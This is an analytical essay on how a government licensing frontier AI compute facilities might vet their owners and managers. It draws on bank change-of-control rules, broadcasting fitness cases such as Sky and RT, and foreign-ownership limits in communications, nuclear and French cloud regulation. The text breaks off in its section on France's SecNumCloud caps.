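# Foreign ownership and fit-and-proper tests for operators of frontier compute facilities

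## Frontier compute facilities, their owners and the licenses proposed for them

Governments vet the owners of businesses they consider sensitive. Bank regulators review anyone who wants to buy a bank, and the United States limits foreign ownership of broadcasters and nuclear power plants. Frontier compute facilities are a newer kind of sensitive business. Each is a data center, or a linked group of them, with enough AI chips to train or run the most capable models. As of December 2026, no known law requires a license to run one, beyond the building, power and environmental permits required of any large industrial site. But there have been proposals to license AI since 2023, and some address the companies that supply the computing power. A government that adopted such a license would have to decide whether to set rules on who may own the license holder.

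Crusoe, a data-center developer, has been building a campus in Abilene, Texas. In May 2025 the Financial Times reported that the plan was for 1.2 gigawatts of power, about what a million American homes use, and some 400,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. The chips alone would cost around $40 billion, and the buildings about $15 billion more. If each chip sustains 10^15 operations per second, which is a fairly cautious guess, the campus would perform 10^26 operations in about three days. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a pending U.S. House of Representatives bill, counts a model as "frontier" if its training takes more computation than that.

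### Who owns what

According to the same newspaper report, the site and the chips at Abilene have different owners. Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl Capital own the site and lease it to Oracle for fifteen years. Oracle buys the chips and runs the computers, so it is both chip owner and operator. OpenAI rents the capacity from Oracle, and JPMorgan lent $9.6 billion towards construction. Each of these companies also has shareholders, some of which are funds with their own investors.

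At other facilities, the operator may lease its chips from a separate company that exists only to borrow the money for them, or one company may own the building and the chips and train its own models on them. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) noted in *Governing Through the Cloud* that some leading AI firms manage their own data centers while others have exclusive partnerships with the largest cloud companies. They wanted AI regulation to cover both arrangements, since otherwise an AI company could escape it by describing its computing as internal.

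The operator is the natural license holder because it decides who gets access to the machines. Heim and colleagues also focused more on legal entities than on buildings. But if Oracle held the license at Abilene, a regulator would examine Oracle's shareholders and, without a further rule, would not examine Blue Owl's investors, the bank, or whoever has a stake in OpenAI.

Four terms from other licensed industries recur in every version of the debate.

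A *beneficial owner* is the person or state that ultimately owns or controls a company, through any number of intermediaries. If a state's investment fund owns 60% of a holding company that owns 60% of an operator, the fund has only a 36% economic interest in the operator. But the fund can normally choose the holding company's board, which can choose the operator's board, so in practice the fund controls the operator.

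*Control* means the power to decide a company's important matters, whether through votes, board seats, vetoes, contracts or debt. Control through contracts or debt is easy to overlook. For example, a lender that owns no shares has a good deal of control if the loan agreement lets it forbid a sale of the equipment or replace the managers after a missed payment.

A *fit-and-proper test* is a regulator's judgment of whether owners and managers are honest, competent and financially sound enough to hold a license. The test need not consider nationality, so a well-funded foreign investor with a clean record may pass and a domestic investor with a fraud conviction may fail. A limit on foreign ownership is therefore a separate tool, even where a single law contains both.

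A *change of control* is a transaction or event that gives a new party control of a license holder. Selling the company is the obvious case, but a lender can also gain control after a default, as can two minority shareholders who agree to vote together. The company and the name on its license stay the same, so a check made only at the time of the application would miss anyone who gained control later.

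### From licensing models to licensing compute providers

The first proposals were to license models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes a period when OpenAI openly advocated licensing powerful frontier models. US policy began to address hardware at about the same time. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to make anyone who acquired or possessed a very large computing cluster report its location and total computing power. The initial threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, or around 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips at the time. The order did not require approval for these clusters, but its reporting requirement is probably the closest the federal government has come to a register of frontier compute facilities. President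 Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Heim and colleagues used that order as their case study. They argued that governments had begun writing rules for AI companies with no good way to detect violations, since most of the information came from the companies themselves. Compute providers, which supply computing power for AI, are well placed to help. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, few firms have that many, and those firms already know whom they bill and how heavily their hardware is used.

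The paper gives providers four jobs. As securers, they protect models and data against theft. As record keepers, they log who uses how much computing power. As verifiers, they check customers' identities and some of their activities. As enforcers, they cut off customers who break the rules, for instance by refusing to run a model that lacks a required license. Airlines and banks are precedents for using private firms this way. Airlines verify passengers' identities and deny boarding to some of them, and banks keep records to stop money laundering.

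Heim and colleagues thought that providers could probably tell a large training run from ordinary use, and measure its size, with data they mostly have already. To answer more detailed questions, such as what data went into a model, they thought providers would need access to the customer's code. Heim and colleagues also conceded that AI work might move to countries with looser rules unless many governments adopted the scheme together.

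A compute provider that polices its customers must be fit to do so, and Heim and colleagues treated regulation of the providers themselves as part of building an oversight scheme. Licensing is the obvious way to regulate them. A regulator could make the license conditional on good security, accurate records and a willingness to turn away paying customers, and could withdraw it from a provider that fell short.

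Ownership matters here because a license of this kind gives a private company information about its customers' most valuable projects and the power to stop them. If a customer's rival or a foreign government owns the company, a regulator might reasonably want to know that before granting the license. Such ownership would not necessarily be a reason to refuse, because strict rules on what the operator may do with the information could be enough.

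Legislators took up parts of the idea. California's 2024 bill SB 1047 would have put duties on compute providers as well as AI developers, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Late that year, a bipartisan group of U.S. senators introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act*, which would have created a Commerce Department office to oversee frontier models, advanced chips and rented computing infrastructure. The bill expired with that Congress. CSIS now sees a consensus emerging, in state AI bills and elsewhere, around implementing and publishing safety frameworks, which are written plans for managing the risks of frontier models. When interest in licensing revived in 2026, the focus was no longer on compute providers, which had been central to the academic proposal.

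### The position in December 2026

An executive order of June 2, 2026 set up voluntary testing of frontier models before release and stated that it did not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement." The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the administration's actions since April nevertheless amount to a de facto licensing regime for models. The dispute does not concern data centers or their owners.

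Three proposals in Congress would go further by statute. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act in a December 3 news release carried by Targeted News Service. Two weeks earlier, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer had published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) presented it as a floor that states could build on, and a discussion draft has followed. The third proposal is Representative Lori Trahan's November revision of the FRONTIER Act. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) highlighted its federal minimum standard and its new category of catastrophic risk from AI systems that improve themselves.

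All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The MONITOR Act is the only real licensing bill, and it would license models, since a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced one. The comparison mentions no license for data centers in any of the bills, and no rule about who may own an AI company.

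The SAFE AI Act could still affect facilities indirectly. According to Hashim and colleagues, the government's AI testing center could require companies to accept limits on how fast capabilities grow, or on the inputs to developing frontier models. Because computing power is one such input, the regulator could limit how much computation an AI company uses, wherever it uses it. But the order would go to the developer, and the operator of the data center would still hold no license. Most of the bill's measures would also take 18 months to come into effect.

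One pending bill, Senator Mark Warner's Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act, does deal with buildings. According to a summary by the law firm King & Spalding, *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), it would apply to data centers with a power demand of 25 megawatts or more, whether or not they do AI work. Abilene's planned demand is 48 times that. Operators would report water and electricity use, backup generators and certain land-use information, and the government would publish the reports. Knowingly failing to report could cost up to $100,000 a day. King & Spalding do not list owners' names among the items to be reported.

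The bill also shows how hard it is to define a facility. Its tax provisions use a second test, under which an "AI data center" has at least one graphics processor and devotes at least 20% of its space or activity (the draft does not specify which) to AI. That could cover a small server room. Neither test was meant to identify only frontier facilities, and neither does, so a licensing law would need its own definition, probably one closer to the computing-speed threshold in the 2023 order.

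### Ownership disclosure for AI developers

American law contains one ownership rule written for frontier AI, section 1428 of New York's General Business Law (New York State Senate, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026). From January 1, 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and contributes to the cost of running the scheme.

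If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately or closely held, the statement must list everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more, and everyone who did at any point in the previous five years. If the developer or its parent is publicly traded, the statement must list only those who own 50% or more. Developers must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owners or the reported facts change materially. The penalty for failing to file, or for leaving false information uncorrected, is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid assessment, a trivial sum for a company of this size.

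Very few people will reach the 50% threshold. Hashim and colleagues reported that Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, which moved it from the 5% list to the 50% one. At that valuation, an investor could hold a stake worth more than $600 billion and still not appear in the New York filing. Federal securities law narrows this gap, because it already requires most holders of more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares to disclose themselves. But the 5% and 50% lists count only ownership interests, not vetoes, board seats or loans, so someone with control but few shares can stay off both.

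The July 2026 U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act copies the two thresholds and the five-year look-back. Developers would renew annually, and the penalty would rise to $10,000 a day. The act would apply to developers that, counting affiliates, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes the bill as the frontier-oversight core of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft released seven weeks earlier.

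Both schemes require owners to be disclosed but not approved. Suppose a private developer reports that a foreign government's fund has bought 30% of it. The developer complies with section 1428 if it files accurately and pays its share, and nothing in the section lets the state reject the filing because of who the owner is. The federal text works the same way. Other laws might still block the purchase.

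The disclosure duties would not reach most data-center operators. The July bill defines a frontier developer as an entity that has trained a frontier model or started to train one. A company that operates the computers for someone else's training run does not obviously fit that definition, and a landlord or a bank plainly does not. Operators that also build frontier models would file as developers. At Abilene, the disclosure duty would fall on the tenant, OpenAI.

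The July text contains something close to a fit-and-proper test for auditors. The largest developers would have to hire an independent verification organization, which would need a federal license. Before granting the license, the Commerce Department would have to find that the applicant had shown its independence from the AI industry. Regulations would require the organization to report its sources of funding, and it would lose its license if a material change compromised its independence. The drafters were thus willing to make a license depend on who backs a company, but only for the firms that inspect AI developers. The developers themselves would only have to fill in a form.

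### Four answers to the ownership question

There are four main positions on how far a government that licensed frontier compute facilities should control who owns and runs them. Under the first, an operator would get a license only if the regulator found its owners and managers honest, competent and financially sound, whatever their nationality. The second would set fixed limits in law, with a cap on foreign stakes and a ban on owners under sanctions. The third would review each investment on its facts and attach conditions, as the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) does when a foreign deal raises national security concerns. The fourth would leave ownership alone and regulate the facility itself, through rules on security, access and customers that bind every operator. US export controls already do something similar by making some data centers abroad meet security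 conditions before they can receive advanced chips.

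## The case for testing the integrity of owners and managers

A license condition is only useful if the people running the facility obey it when no inspector is present. In the scheme that Heim and colleagues proposed, a regulator could inspect some of the operator's work but would rely on the operator's own reports for the rest. A dishonest owner can appoint managers who will falsify those reports. An owner who is running out of money poses a different risk, because security is expensive and the customer whom the operator ought to turn away may be the one offering to pay most.

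A fit-and-proper test would require anyone who controls a frontier compute facility, whatever their nationality, to show that they are honest, competent and solvent before getting a license. Checking in advance makes more sense here than in most industries, because a later fine cannot recover a stolen model.

Heim and colleagues also warned that compute providers have an unusually strong incentive to collude with AI developers on false reports when they build models themselves or have close financial ties to the developer they would be policing, because both sides profit from rapid progress. They suggested a whistleblower scheme and, in the longer term, rules like those for banks to ensure that providers are fit for the role and independent enough of their customers. They did not work out how a regulator would judge an individual owner, which banking law covers in great detail.

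### How the American bank test works

Under the Change in Bank Control Act, anyone who wants to take control of a U.S. bank must first notify a federal regulator. For national banks, that regulator is the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), part of the Treasury. The OCC's manual for applicants, *Change in Bank Control* (2023), sets out the procedure.

A buyer must file at least 60 days before acquiring the power to vote 25% of any class of the bank's voting shares or to direct its management or policies in some other way. The OCC also presumes that a buyer has control at 10% of a class if the class is publicly registered or if nobody else would hold more of it. Companies that buy banks often need the Federal Reserve's approval under a separate statute instead.

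An investor with a stake of between 10% and 25% can usually avoid the presumption by promising to be passive. The investor agrees to stay off the board, to have at most one representative on it, and to let management vote the shares at or above the 10% threshold in proportion to everyone else's votes. It also agrees that breaking any of these promises will count as intentionally exercising control. This option is not available to an investor who holds at least 15% of a voting class and a third of the bank's total equity.

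The OCC adds together the holdings of people who act in concert, so buyers can't avoid review by splitting a stake among friends. It presumes that close relatives, companies under common control and parties to a voting agreement act in concert. Four siblings with 7% each would have to file jointly as a single 28% owner.

The buyer fills in one form about the deal and another about their own life and finances. They must explain gaps in their employment history, show how they will pay for the shares and service any debt, and describe planned changes to the bank's business. Within ten days of filing, they must announce the purchase in a local newspaper so that the public can comment. The OCC checks the information independently and can subpoena records and take testimony to find out whether a buyer lied. This process depends on the applicant naming the real buyers, which the backers of BCCI,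 the bank at the center of a vast fraud exposed in 1991, did not do.

The OCC may refuse a bank purchase if it would harm competition or the deposit insurance fund, if the buyer's finances or the bank's prospects could endanger the bank or its depositors, or if the buyer withholds required information. Most relevant here, it may also refuse if the "competence, experience, or integrity" of the buyer or the proposed managers makes their control contrary to the interests of depositors or the public.

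Under the manual, the OCC has significant concerns about a buyer who has been through legal or regulatory proceedings, at home or abroad, that ended in an order, undertaking or agreement over fraud, dishonesty, breach of trust, organized crime or violations of financial law. It has similar concerns about a buyer who ran or controlled a company that went into receivership, or who has enough debt to put pressure on the bank. None of these automatically disqualifies the buyer, who can submit evidence that the conduct has stopped or no longer matters, and can offer to raise more capital.

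Once the file is complete, the OCC has 60 days to decide. It can extend this by 30 days, and then twice more by up to 45 days each for reasons such as missing information or an uncooperative applicant, for a maximum of 180 days. If it misses the deadline, the buyer may go ahead. If it refuses, the buyer has ten days to request a hearing before an administrative judge, who recommends a decision to the Comptroller. After that, the buyer can go to court.

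Nationality plays a small part in the test. Directors of a national bank must be U.S. citizens, although the OCC can waive this for a minority of the board. A foreigner can still own the bank. If that person already owns a bank abroad, the OCC will want to know how the home country's supervisors view that bank.

### The European version

The European Union sets a lower threshold. A "qualifying holding" is 10% or more of a bank's capital or votes, or any smaller stake that allows significant influence over its management. In the countries that share the European Central Bank's (ECB) system of bank supervision, the national regulator prepares the file and the ECB decides whether to allow the purchase. The ECB's *Guide on qualifying holding procedures* takes its criteria from an EU directive. They cover the buyer's reputation, the quality of any new managers, the buyer's financial soundness,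 the bank's ability to keep meeting its regulatory requirements, and any suspicion of money laundering. According to A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes draft guide on qualifying holding procedures*, buyers who fail to notify may lose their votes, depending on national law.

The reputation criterion can apply to people whom a test based only on capital would not cover. *YH v European Central Bank*, decided by the General Court in 2025, concerned the wife of one of the main owners of M.M. Warburg, a German private bank. Her husband planned to give her a special share in a family holding company, with 0.01% of the company's capital and 51% of its votes. The holding company owned 40.24% of the group that owned the bank. The ECB concluded that the group's shareholders voted together, so it treated her as acquiring 100% of the votes in the bank.

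The ECB refused, partly because she had never worked in banking and had not had a paid job for 16 years. It also expected her husband to influence her, not only because they were married but because he would keep the right to the profits on most of the holding company's shares, she had no regular income of her own, and she had said she might ask his advice. It had serious doubts about him because of an investigation into share trades that the bank made, allegedly to evade tax, while he was a managing director, although no court had convicted him.

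The General Court, the EU's lower court, upheld the refusal in November 2025. It held that reputation includes competence as well as integrity, and that a regulator may consider the reputation of people close to the buyer. A clean criminal record does not prove integrity, especially while allegations persist. The court also described the assessment as forward-looking, because it is meant to stop threats to a bank before they materialize. Regulators can therefore refuse people whom prosecutors could not convict.

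### Vetting managers, and what the figures show

The ECB also vets the people who run the largest banks, using five criteria: experience, reputation, conflicts of interest, time commitment, and whether the board as a whole has the right mix of skills. The ECB reported 1,672 of these assessments in its annual report for 2025. About two-thirds concerned board members who supervise, a quarter concerned executives, and most of the rest concerned staff in other key posts. The average case took 113 days.

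The ECB had concerns in 40.85% of cases, most often about time, experience or conflicts of interest. About 9% of decisions came with conditions, obligations or recommendations, down from 14.5% a year earlier. In 30 cases, less than 2% of the year's total, the bank withdrew a candidate after the ECB signaled that it might refuse. Withdrawals were also rare among prospective owners. The ECB received 110 notices of new or increased qualifying holdings in 2025, and buyers withdrew three because the assessment was going badly.

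Few people may fail because dishonest people expect to fail and never apply, or because the test is mostly paperwork and dishonest people pass. These figures are consistent with either explanation. The most common concerns suggest that day-to-day vetting of managers deals more with overcommitted directors than with dishonest ones. That has some value, but it is not the main reason to vet the owners of a frontier compute facility.

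To find out whether vetting improves conduct, a researcher would have to compare later misconduct at banks subject to vetting with misconduct at similar banks that were not. Italy may offer such a comparison. A change in Italian law stopped reassessments of reappointed directors unless important new facts had come up, and the ECB attributes most of the drop in its caseload between 2023 and 2024 to this change. If repeated vetting improves conduct, Italian banks should have somewhat more misconduct in the following years than comparable banks elsewhere. Even a clear result would apply only partly to compute, because banking supervisors see thousands of candidates and have had decades to learn what predicts trouble, while a compute regulator might see a few dozen people a year.

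### Fitness to broadcast

Broadcasting regulators have had to deal with misconduct in an owner's other businesses and with an owner's ties to a hostile state. A compute regulator would face both problems too.

Britain's broadcasting regulator, Ofcom, may license a broadcaster only if it is satisfied that the applicant is a "fit and proper person." It must also do all it can to remove a license holder that stops being one, so it can review a license holder's fitness at any time. In 2012 it reviewed British Sky Broadcasting (Sky) after a phone-hacking scandal at newspapers belonging to Rupert Murdoch's News Corporation, which owned about 40% of Sky's parent company.

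Ofcom held in its *Decision under Section 3(3) of the Broadcasting Act 1990* that misconduct outside broadcasting can count against a company's fitness to hold a license. Otherwise, even very serious wrongdoing in another business would be no obstacle to a license. Ofcom also held that a company's fitness can depend on the character of anyone able to influence it, including every director and every shareholder with a significant stake.

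Most of the decision was about Murdoch's son James, who had chaired the newspaper company and sat on the board of Sky's parent. In 2008 he approved a settlement that gave one hacking victim at least £425,000 in damages. That was 70% above the highest figure the company's barrister had thought likely, and James did not ask to read the barrister's opinion. Ofcom found that his conduct repeatedly fell short of what it would expect from a chief executive and chairman. It did not find a reasonable basis for concluding that he knew of widespread wrongdoing or joined a cover-up. A commentary published by the LSE noted that Ofcom had never before given an opinion on a director's duties.

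Sky kept its licenses because James Murdoch had stepped down as chairman, thirteen other directors could restrain him, and Sky had a good record of following broadcasting rules. Only three of those directors had links to News Corporation. So a shareholder or director with a poor record does not necessarily make a company unfit, and the outcome depends on how much influence that person has and who can check it. This reasoning would help a widely held cloud company with an independent board, but not an operator whose founder controls most of the votes.

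In 2022, Ofcom revoked the license of RT, the Russian state-funded news channel, after finding the license holder unfit. The license holder had no shareholders. According to Ofcom's *Notice of a Decision under Section 3(3) of the Broadcasting Act 1990*, the ten members of a Russian association controlled the license holder, which received subsidies from the Russian state every year. Ofcom set a high threshold for finding it unfit, because revoking a license interferes with freedom of expression. It also did not treat dependence on a badly behaved government as decisive on its own, since many state-funded channels would then fail the test.

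Ofcom thought that the invasion of Ukraine made this case exceptional. Britain had sanctioned President Putin and RT's editor-in-chief, and Russia had just introduced prison terms of up to 15 years for spreading "false" information about its army. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's summary, RT could not report on Ukraine under that law and still comply with Britain's impartiality rules. The personal honesty of RT's managers made no difference to that conflict. The same reasoning could disqualify a compute owner whose home government can order it to break its license conditions. In such cases, an integrity test would partly serve the same purpose as a foreign-ownership rule.

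The procedure took only ten days. Ofcom gave notice on March 8, 2022, allowed two days for a reply and then extended the deadline to March 15. RT said that this was too short and declined to attend a hearing. Ofcom's *Decision* (2022) revoked the license on March 18, citing 29 open investigations into RT's coverage and an earlier fine of £200,000. Ofcom found breaches in all 29 cases, but only after the revocation. RT was already off the air in Britain because of EU sanctions, so the speed did little practical harm, but revoking a working data center's license as quickly could cut off every customer.

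American law directs the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a broadcaster's character as well as its citizenship, and sets separate limits on foreign ownership. The D.C. Circuit (2000), a federal appeals court, explained in *Contemporary Media v. Fed. Commun. Comm'n* that the FCC had no express policy on character for many years. The FCC considered a wide range of factors and sometimes reached inconsistent results, so it adopted a written policy in 1986.

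Under the new policy, the FCC would consider only felony convictions that seemed directly linked to an applicant's tendency to tell the truth and follow FCC rules, as the Roanoke Times' *FCC Modifies Rule on Criminals, Licenses* (1990) reported. The U.S. Court of Appeals quoted an exception for misconduct outside broadcasting "so egregious as to shock the conscience." In 1990 the FCC decided that the policy was too narrow and went back to considering criminal records more broadly.

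Lying to the regulator counts separately against an owner's character. In one renewal case before the FCC, a judge found that the man who prepared the application knew he had felony convictions that the form required him to disclose. The judge also objected to "candorless testimony" at the hearing. According to the Broadcast Law Blog, the FCC may even block an owner who fails the character test from selling the business, because it doesn't want a wrongdoer to profit from a government license.

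### Who and what a compute test would cover

A test for compute operators would start with the directors and senior managers of the license holder. It should probably also cover a few people below board level, as the ECB's test does. At a frontier facility, these would be the heads of physical security, cybersecurity and customer checks, who could do serious damage without owning any shares.

A 10% ownership threshold would be fairly cheap to administer, since no more than ten people can each hold 10% of the same class of shares. The Warburg case shows why the law would also need to cover people with smaller stakes but special voting rights, and groups who vote together. At the Abilene campus, the site's owners, Crusoe and Blue Owl, would be covered only if their contracts gave them power over how Oracle runs the machines. The same would be true of OpenAI, the customer, and the worry about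 collusion is a good reason to read its contract carefully.

Fraud is the easiest kind of misconduct to include in an integrity test. Export-control violations also belong there because, as the OCC says of banks, breaches of the laws closest to the licensed business raise special concerns. Someone who has smuggled chips, or knowingly rented them to a forbidden customer, has already done what the license is supposed to prevent. But large technology companies make many shipments and some paperwork errors. If every export-control settlement counted equally, the test might exclude the most experienced operators, so a regulator should give most weight to violations that were deliberate, repeated, or known to senior managers.

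False statements to regulators arguably deserve the most weight, because so much of the proposed oversight would depend on the operator's reports. The FCC's narrow 1986 policy is a better model here than its broader successor, since a conviction for drunk driving, for example, is weak evidence that someone will falsify a log of computing use.

Broken safety commitments are harder to assess in a fit-and-proper test. If an operator promised a government that it would keep certain customers out and then let them in, that should clearly count against it. Breaches of voluntary safety frameworks are less clear-cut, because companies write these frameworks themselves and can usually change them. A regulator that withdrew licenses over broken voluntary promises would encourage companies to promise less. A reasonable compromise would be to count breaches of binding commitments, and to count breaches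 of voluntary ones only when the company misled people about whether it was keeping them.

Solvency may need more attention than it gets in broadcasting. A chip purchase on the scale of Abilene's may require heavy borrowing, so the regulator would want to know whether the operator could keep paying for security if its main customer left. Competence matters mostly for managers. A pension fund with 12% of the shares and no say in operations doesn't need to know how to run a data center, and the EU guidelines that the General Court applied likewise require less of owners with little influence.

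### Is "fit and proper" too vague?

Critics can point out that these same regulators have reached conflicting judgments. In the Warburg case, Germany's banking regulator proposed allowing the purchase, and the ECB refused it a month later. The FCC changed its position on criminal records within four years. A standard that sensible officials can apply so differently also leaves room for political favoritism.

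The usual remedy is to write down the criteria, as the FCC did in 1986 and the OCC does in its manual. EU authorities have joint guidelines and check how consistently supervisors use them. Allen & Overy's *EBA peer review report on ESAs guidelines on qualifying holdings* describes a review of all 27 member states, which recommended more guidance on large and complex acquisitions. Nearly all frontier compute deals would be large and complex. Written criteria cannot remove all judgment, and a closed list would be a mistake because owners would find misconduct that was not on it.

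Applicants also need to know the case against them. The OCC must tell a buyer about adverse information and let them correct or challenge it before deciding. The Federal Reserve sends written reasons within three days of a refusal. In the Warburg case, the ECB sent the applicant a draft decision and considered their comments before making it final.

Deadlines are less reliable than they look, because the review period normally starts only when the regulator calls the file complete. The Warburg applicant first gave notice in November 2021, but her 60 working days did not start until February 2023. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Court Rules FDIC May Not Refuse to Consider Change in Bank Control* describes a ruling against the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, an American bank regulator, which had declined to consider a notice that it called incomplete. The court held that the agency had made the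 statutory deadline meaningless and had denied the buyer judicial review. A compute law could avoid this problem by limiting how long the regulator may keep asking for documents.

Appeals sometimes succeed. The ECB opposed former Italian prime minister Silvio Berlusconi's holding in Banca Mediolanum, partly because of his reputation. Mondaq's *The Berlusconi Case Round N°2* recounts his argument that there had been no "acquisition" to review, since the bank had merely absorbed its parent company. He lost in the General Court in 2022, but the EU's highest court reversed the result in 2024.

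Judges are reluctant, though, to second-guess a regulator's view of someone's character. In the Warburg case, the General Court checked only for errors of law, factual errors and manifest errors of assessment, and its judgment came two and a half years after the refusal. By the time a buyer of AI chips won such a case, the chips could be out of date. A compute law would need a quicker form of review, at least as a first step. One precedent is the Federal Reserve's rule for individuals it rejects at savings and loan holding companies. They have 15 days to appeal, and the Board must send its final decision within 60 days, according to the eCFR, the online code of federal regulations.

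## The case for fixed limits on foreign and sanctioned ownership

Judging someone's character takes evidence, hearings and time. The buyer in the Warburg case first gave notice in 2021 and was still in court in 2025. A regulator needs little more than an accurate list of an operator's shareholders to enforce a 20% cap on foreign ownership.

With a fixed limit, investors and lenders also know whether a deal is legal before they spend money negotiating it. An operator short of cash, or a foreign ministry that wants good relations with the investor's government, can lobby a reviewing committee to approve a deal, but officials applying a fixed limit are harder to lobby because they can't make exceptions. The limit also allows a regulator to turn down an ally's fund without accusing the ally of anything.

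The best argument for fixed limits concerns state owners. An integrity test is based on an owner's record, and a sovereign wealth fund may have an excellent one. But nobody can tell from that record what the fund's government might order it to do in five years, which matters more. If one such order could lead to the theft of a frontier model, it may be worth refusing some harmless owners to be sure of refusing the dangerous one.

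All this assumes that the limits hold. Several well-known ones are softer than they look.

### The 20% and 25% limits in communications law

Section 310 of the U.S. Communications Act, whose predecessor dates from 1912, restricts who may hold a radio license. According to govinfo's *Title 47*, no foreign government or its representative may hold a station license. Foreign individuals, foreign companies, and companies in which foreigners own or vote more than one-fifth of the stock may not hold broadcast or common carrier licenses (common carriers include phone companies). When foreigners own or vote more than one-fourth of a company that controls the license holder, the FCC may refuse or revoke the license if it finds that doing so would serve the public interest.

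So 20% is a limit, while 25% is only a trigger for review. The FCC pointed out in 2013 that the law has always let it approve foreign ownership above 25%. With its approval, a foreign buyer can own all of an American broadcaster through a U.S. parent company. The FCC has also relaxed the 20% limit for common carriers when the foreign money comes through a U.S. company that does not control the license holder.

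Under the FCC's rules, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Citizenship and filing requirements under section 310(b) of the Communications Act*, a license holder must get approval before total foreign ownership of its U.S. parent passes 25% of either the equity or the votes. Its petition must generally also seek specific approval for each foreign investor with more than 5%, although some passive investors are exempt.

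The FCC looks closely at investment funds, which matters for data centers because much of their money comes through limited partnerships. The FCC treats an investor as holding all of the partnership's votes unless the partnership agreement keeps that investor out of management. For example, if a foreign pension fund contributes 2% of the capital of a partnership that owns 30% of the U.S. parent, the FCC counts it as holding 30% of the parent's votes. If the agreement keeps the pension fund out of management, the FCC counts it as holding 0.6%. Investment funds therefore have a good reason to state in their agreements that their investors are passive.

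The FCC updated these rules in an order that took effect on May 11, 2026. According to the Federal Register (2026), a noncontrolling foreign investor can get advance approval to increase its stake to as much as 49.99%. The order also gave private companies a safe harbor for accidental breaches that had previously covered only public companies. License holders had told the FCC that they struggled to prevent changes in the funds above them in the ownership chain.

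A compute law would run into the same problem. Foreigners own about a sixth of all American shares, so a widely held cloud company could exceed a 20% limit on total foreign ownership without anyone trying to buy control of it. A limit on each foreign holder would avoid this, as would a limit that ignored small portfolio stakes.

### The nuclear ownership bar and Calvert Cliffs 3

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 sounds stricter. It forbids the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to license a power reactor to a company if the NRC knows or has reason to believe that a foreign person, company or government owns, controls or dominates it. Under the NRC's rules, such a company could not apply for a license.

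The act sets no percentage threshold for foreign ownership. Under the NRC's review guidance, the test was whether a foreign interest had the power, "whether or not exercised," to decide matters affecting the applicant's management or operations. In general, no particular size of stake decided eligibility, but a wholly foreign-owned company was ineligible unless U.S. citizens largely owned its foreign parent.

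That exception decided the best-known case. UniStar, a joint venture between the American company Constellation Energy and the French utility EDF, applied in July 2007 to build a French-designed reactor at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland. World Nuclear News' *Ownership issues block Unistar licence* reports that EDF bought out Constellation in late 2010, after the cost of federal loan guarantees made the project unaffordable for Constellation. EDF then owned all of UniStar, and the French state owned 85% of EDF.

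UniStar proposed a "Negation Action Plan" that would have given a committee of U.S. citizens on its board exclusive power over matters that the law required Americans to control. NRC staff rejected the plan in April 2011. The Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Order (Granting Summary Disposition of Contention 1)* (2012) held UniStar ineligible and gave it 60 days to find an American partner before the case closed. The NRC's commissioners declined to review the decision, as Power Magazine's *NRC Denies UniStar’s Petition for Review of Foreign-Ownership Issue* reported.

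The case shows how a fixed limit can simplify a decision. Nobody disputed the facts, so the board did not need a trial on ownership, and it did not have to predict whether the American committee would stand up to EDF. But the limit was clear only at 100% foreign ownership. If EDF had kept a partner with, say, a 10% stake, the NRC would have had to work out who really controlled the company.

In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress later lifted the bar on reactor ownership for investors from 37 allied countries: India and 36 members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies. The NRC's *Exceptions From Foreign Ownership, Control, or Domination* (2026) put this change into the agency's rules, and the NRC (2026) confirmed that it would take effect on July 7, 2026. Investors from these countries may now own up to 100% of a reactor, according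 to Pillsbury's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission direct final rule ADVANCE Act FOCD exceptions*, so French ownership alone would no longer rule out a project like Calvert Cliffs 3.

Turkey belongs to the OECD but is not on the list, because its defense procurement agency was under certain U.S. sanctions on July 9, 2024, the day the act became law. Since only sanctions in place on that date count, lifting them would not add Turkey to the list, and sanctioning a listed country's government now would not remove that country.

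The NRC must still find that a license would not harm national security or public health and safety, and it will check current sanctions lists when it does. The Breakthrough Institute's *Allowing Foreign Ownership of Nuclear Generation Is a Net Positive*, which supports the change, criticizes the NRC for never having published a method for making this finding. An applicant can't tell how much weight the NRC will give its country of origin. The reform probably allows more useful investment, but it makes licensing decisions less predictable.

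The exemption also covers corporations incorporated in a listed country. As written, that could include an Irish company with a Chinese owner, leaving the NRC to address the owner through its security finding. Pillsbury notes that the rule does not settle how the NRC will treat structures involving investors from unlisted countries. A compute law that copied the list should specify whether it applies to the country of the immediate shareholder or of the beneficial owner.

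### France's caps for cloud providers

France has a numerical limit much closer to data centers. Its cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, awards a label called SecNumCloud to cloud services that it considers safe for sensitive data. Under version 3.2 of the standard, from 2022, no single entity based outside the European Union may hold more than 24% of a provider's capital or votes, directly or indirectly, and such entities together may hold no more than 39%. They also may not have a veto or the power to appoint most of the board. The provider must have its headquarters in the EU.

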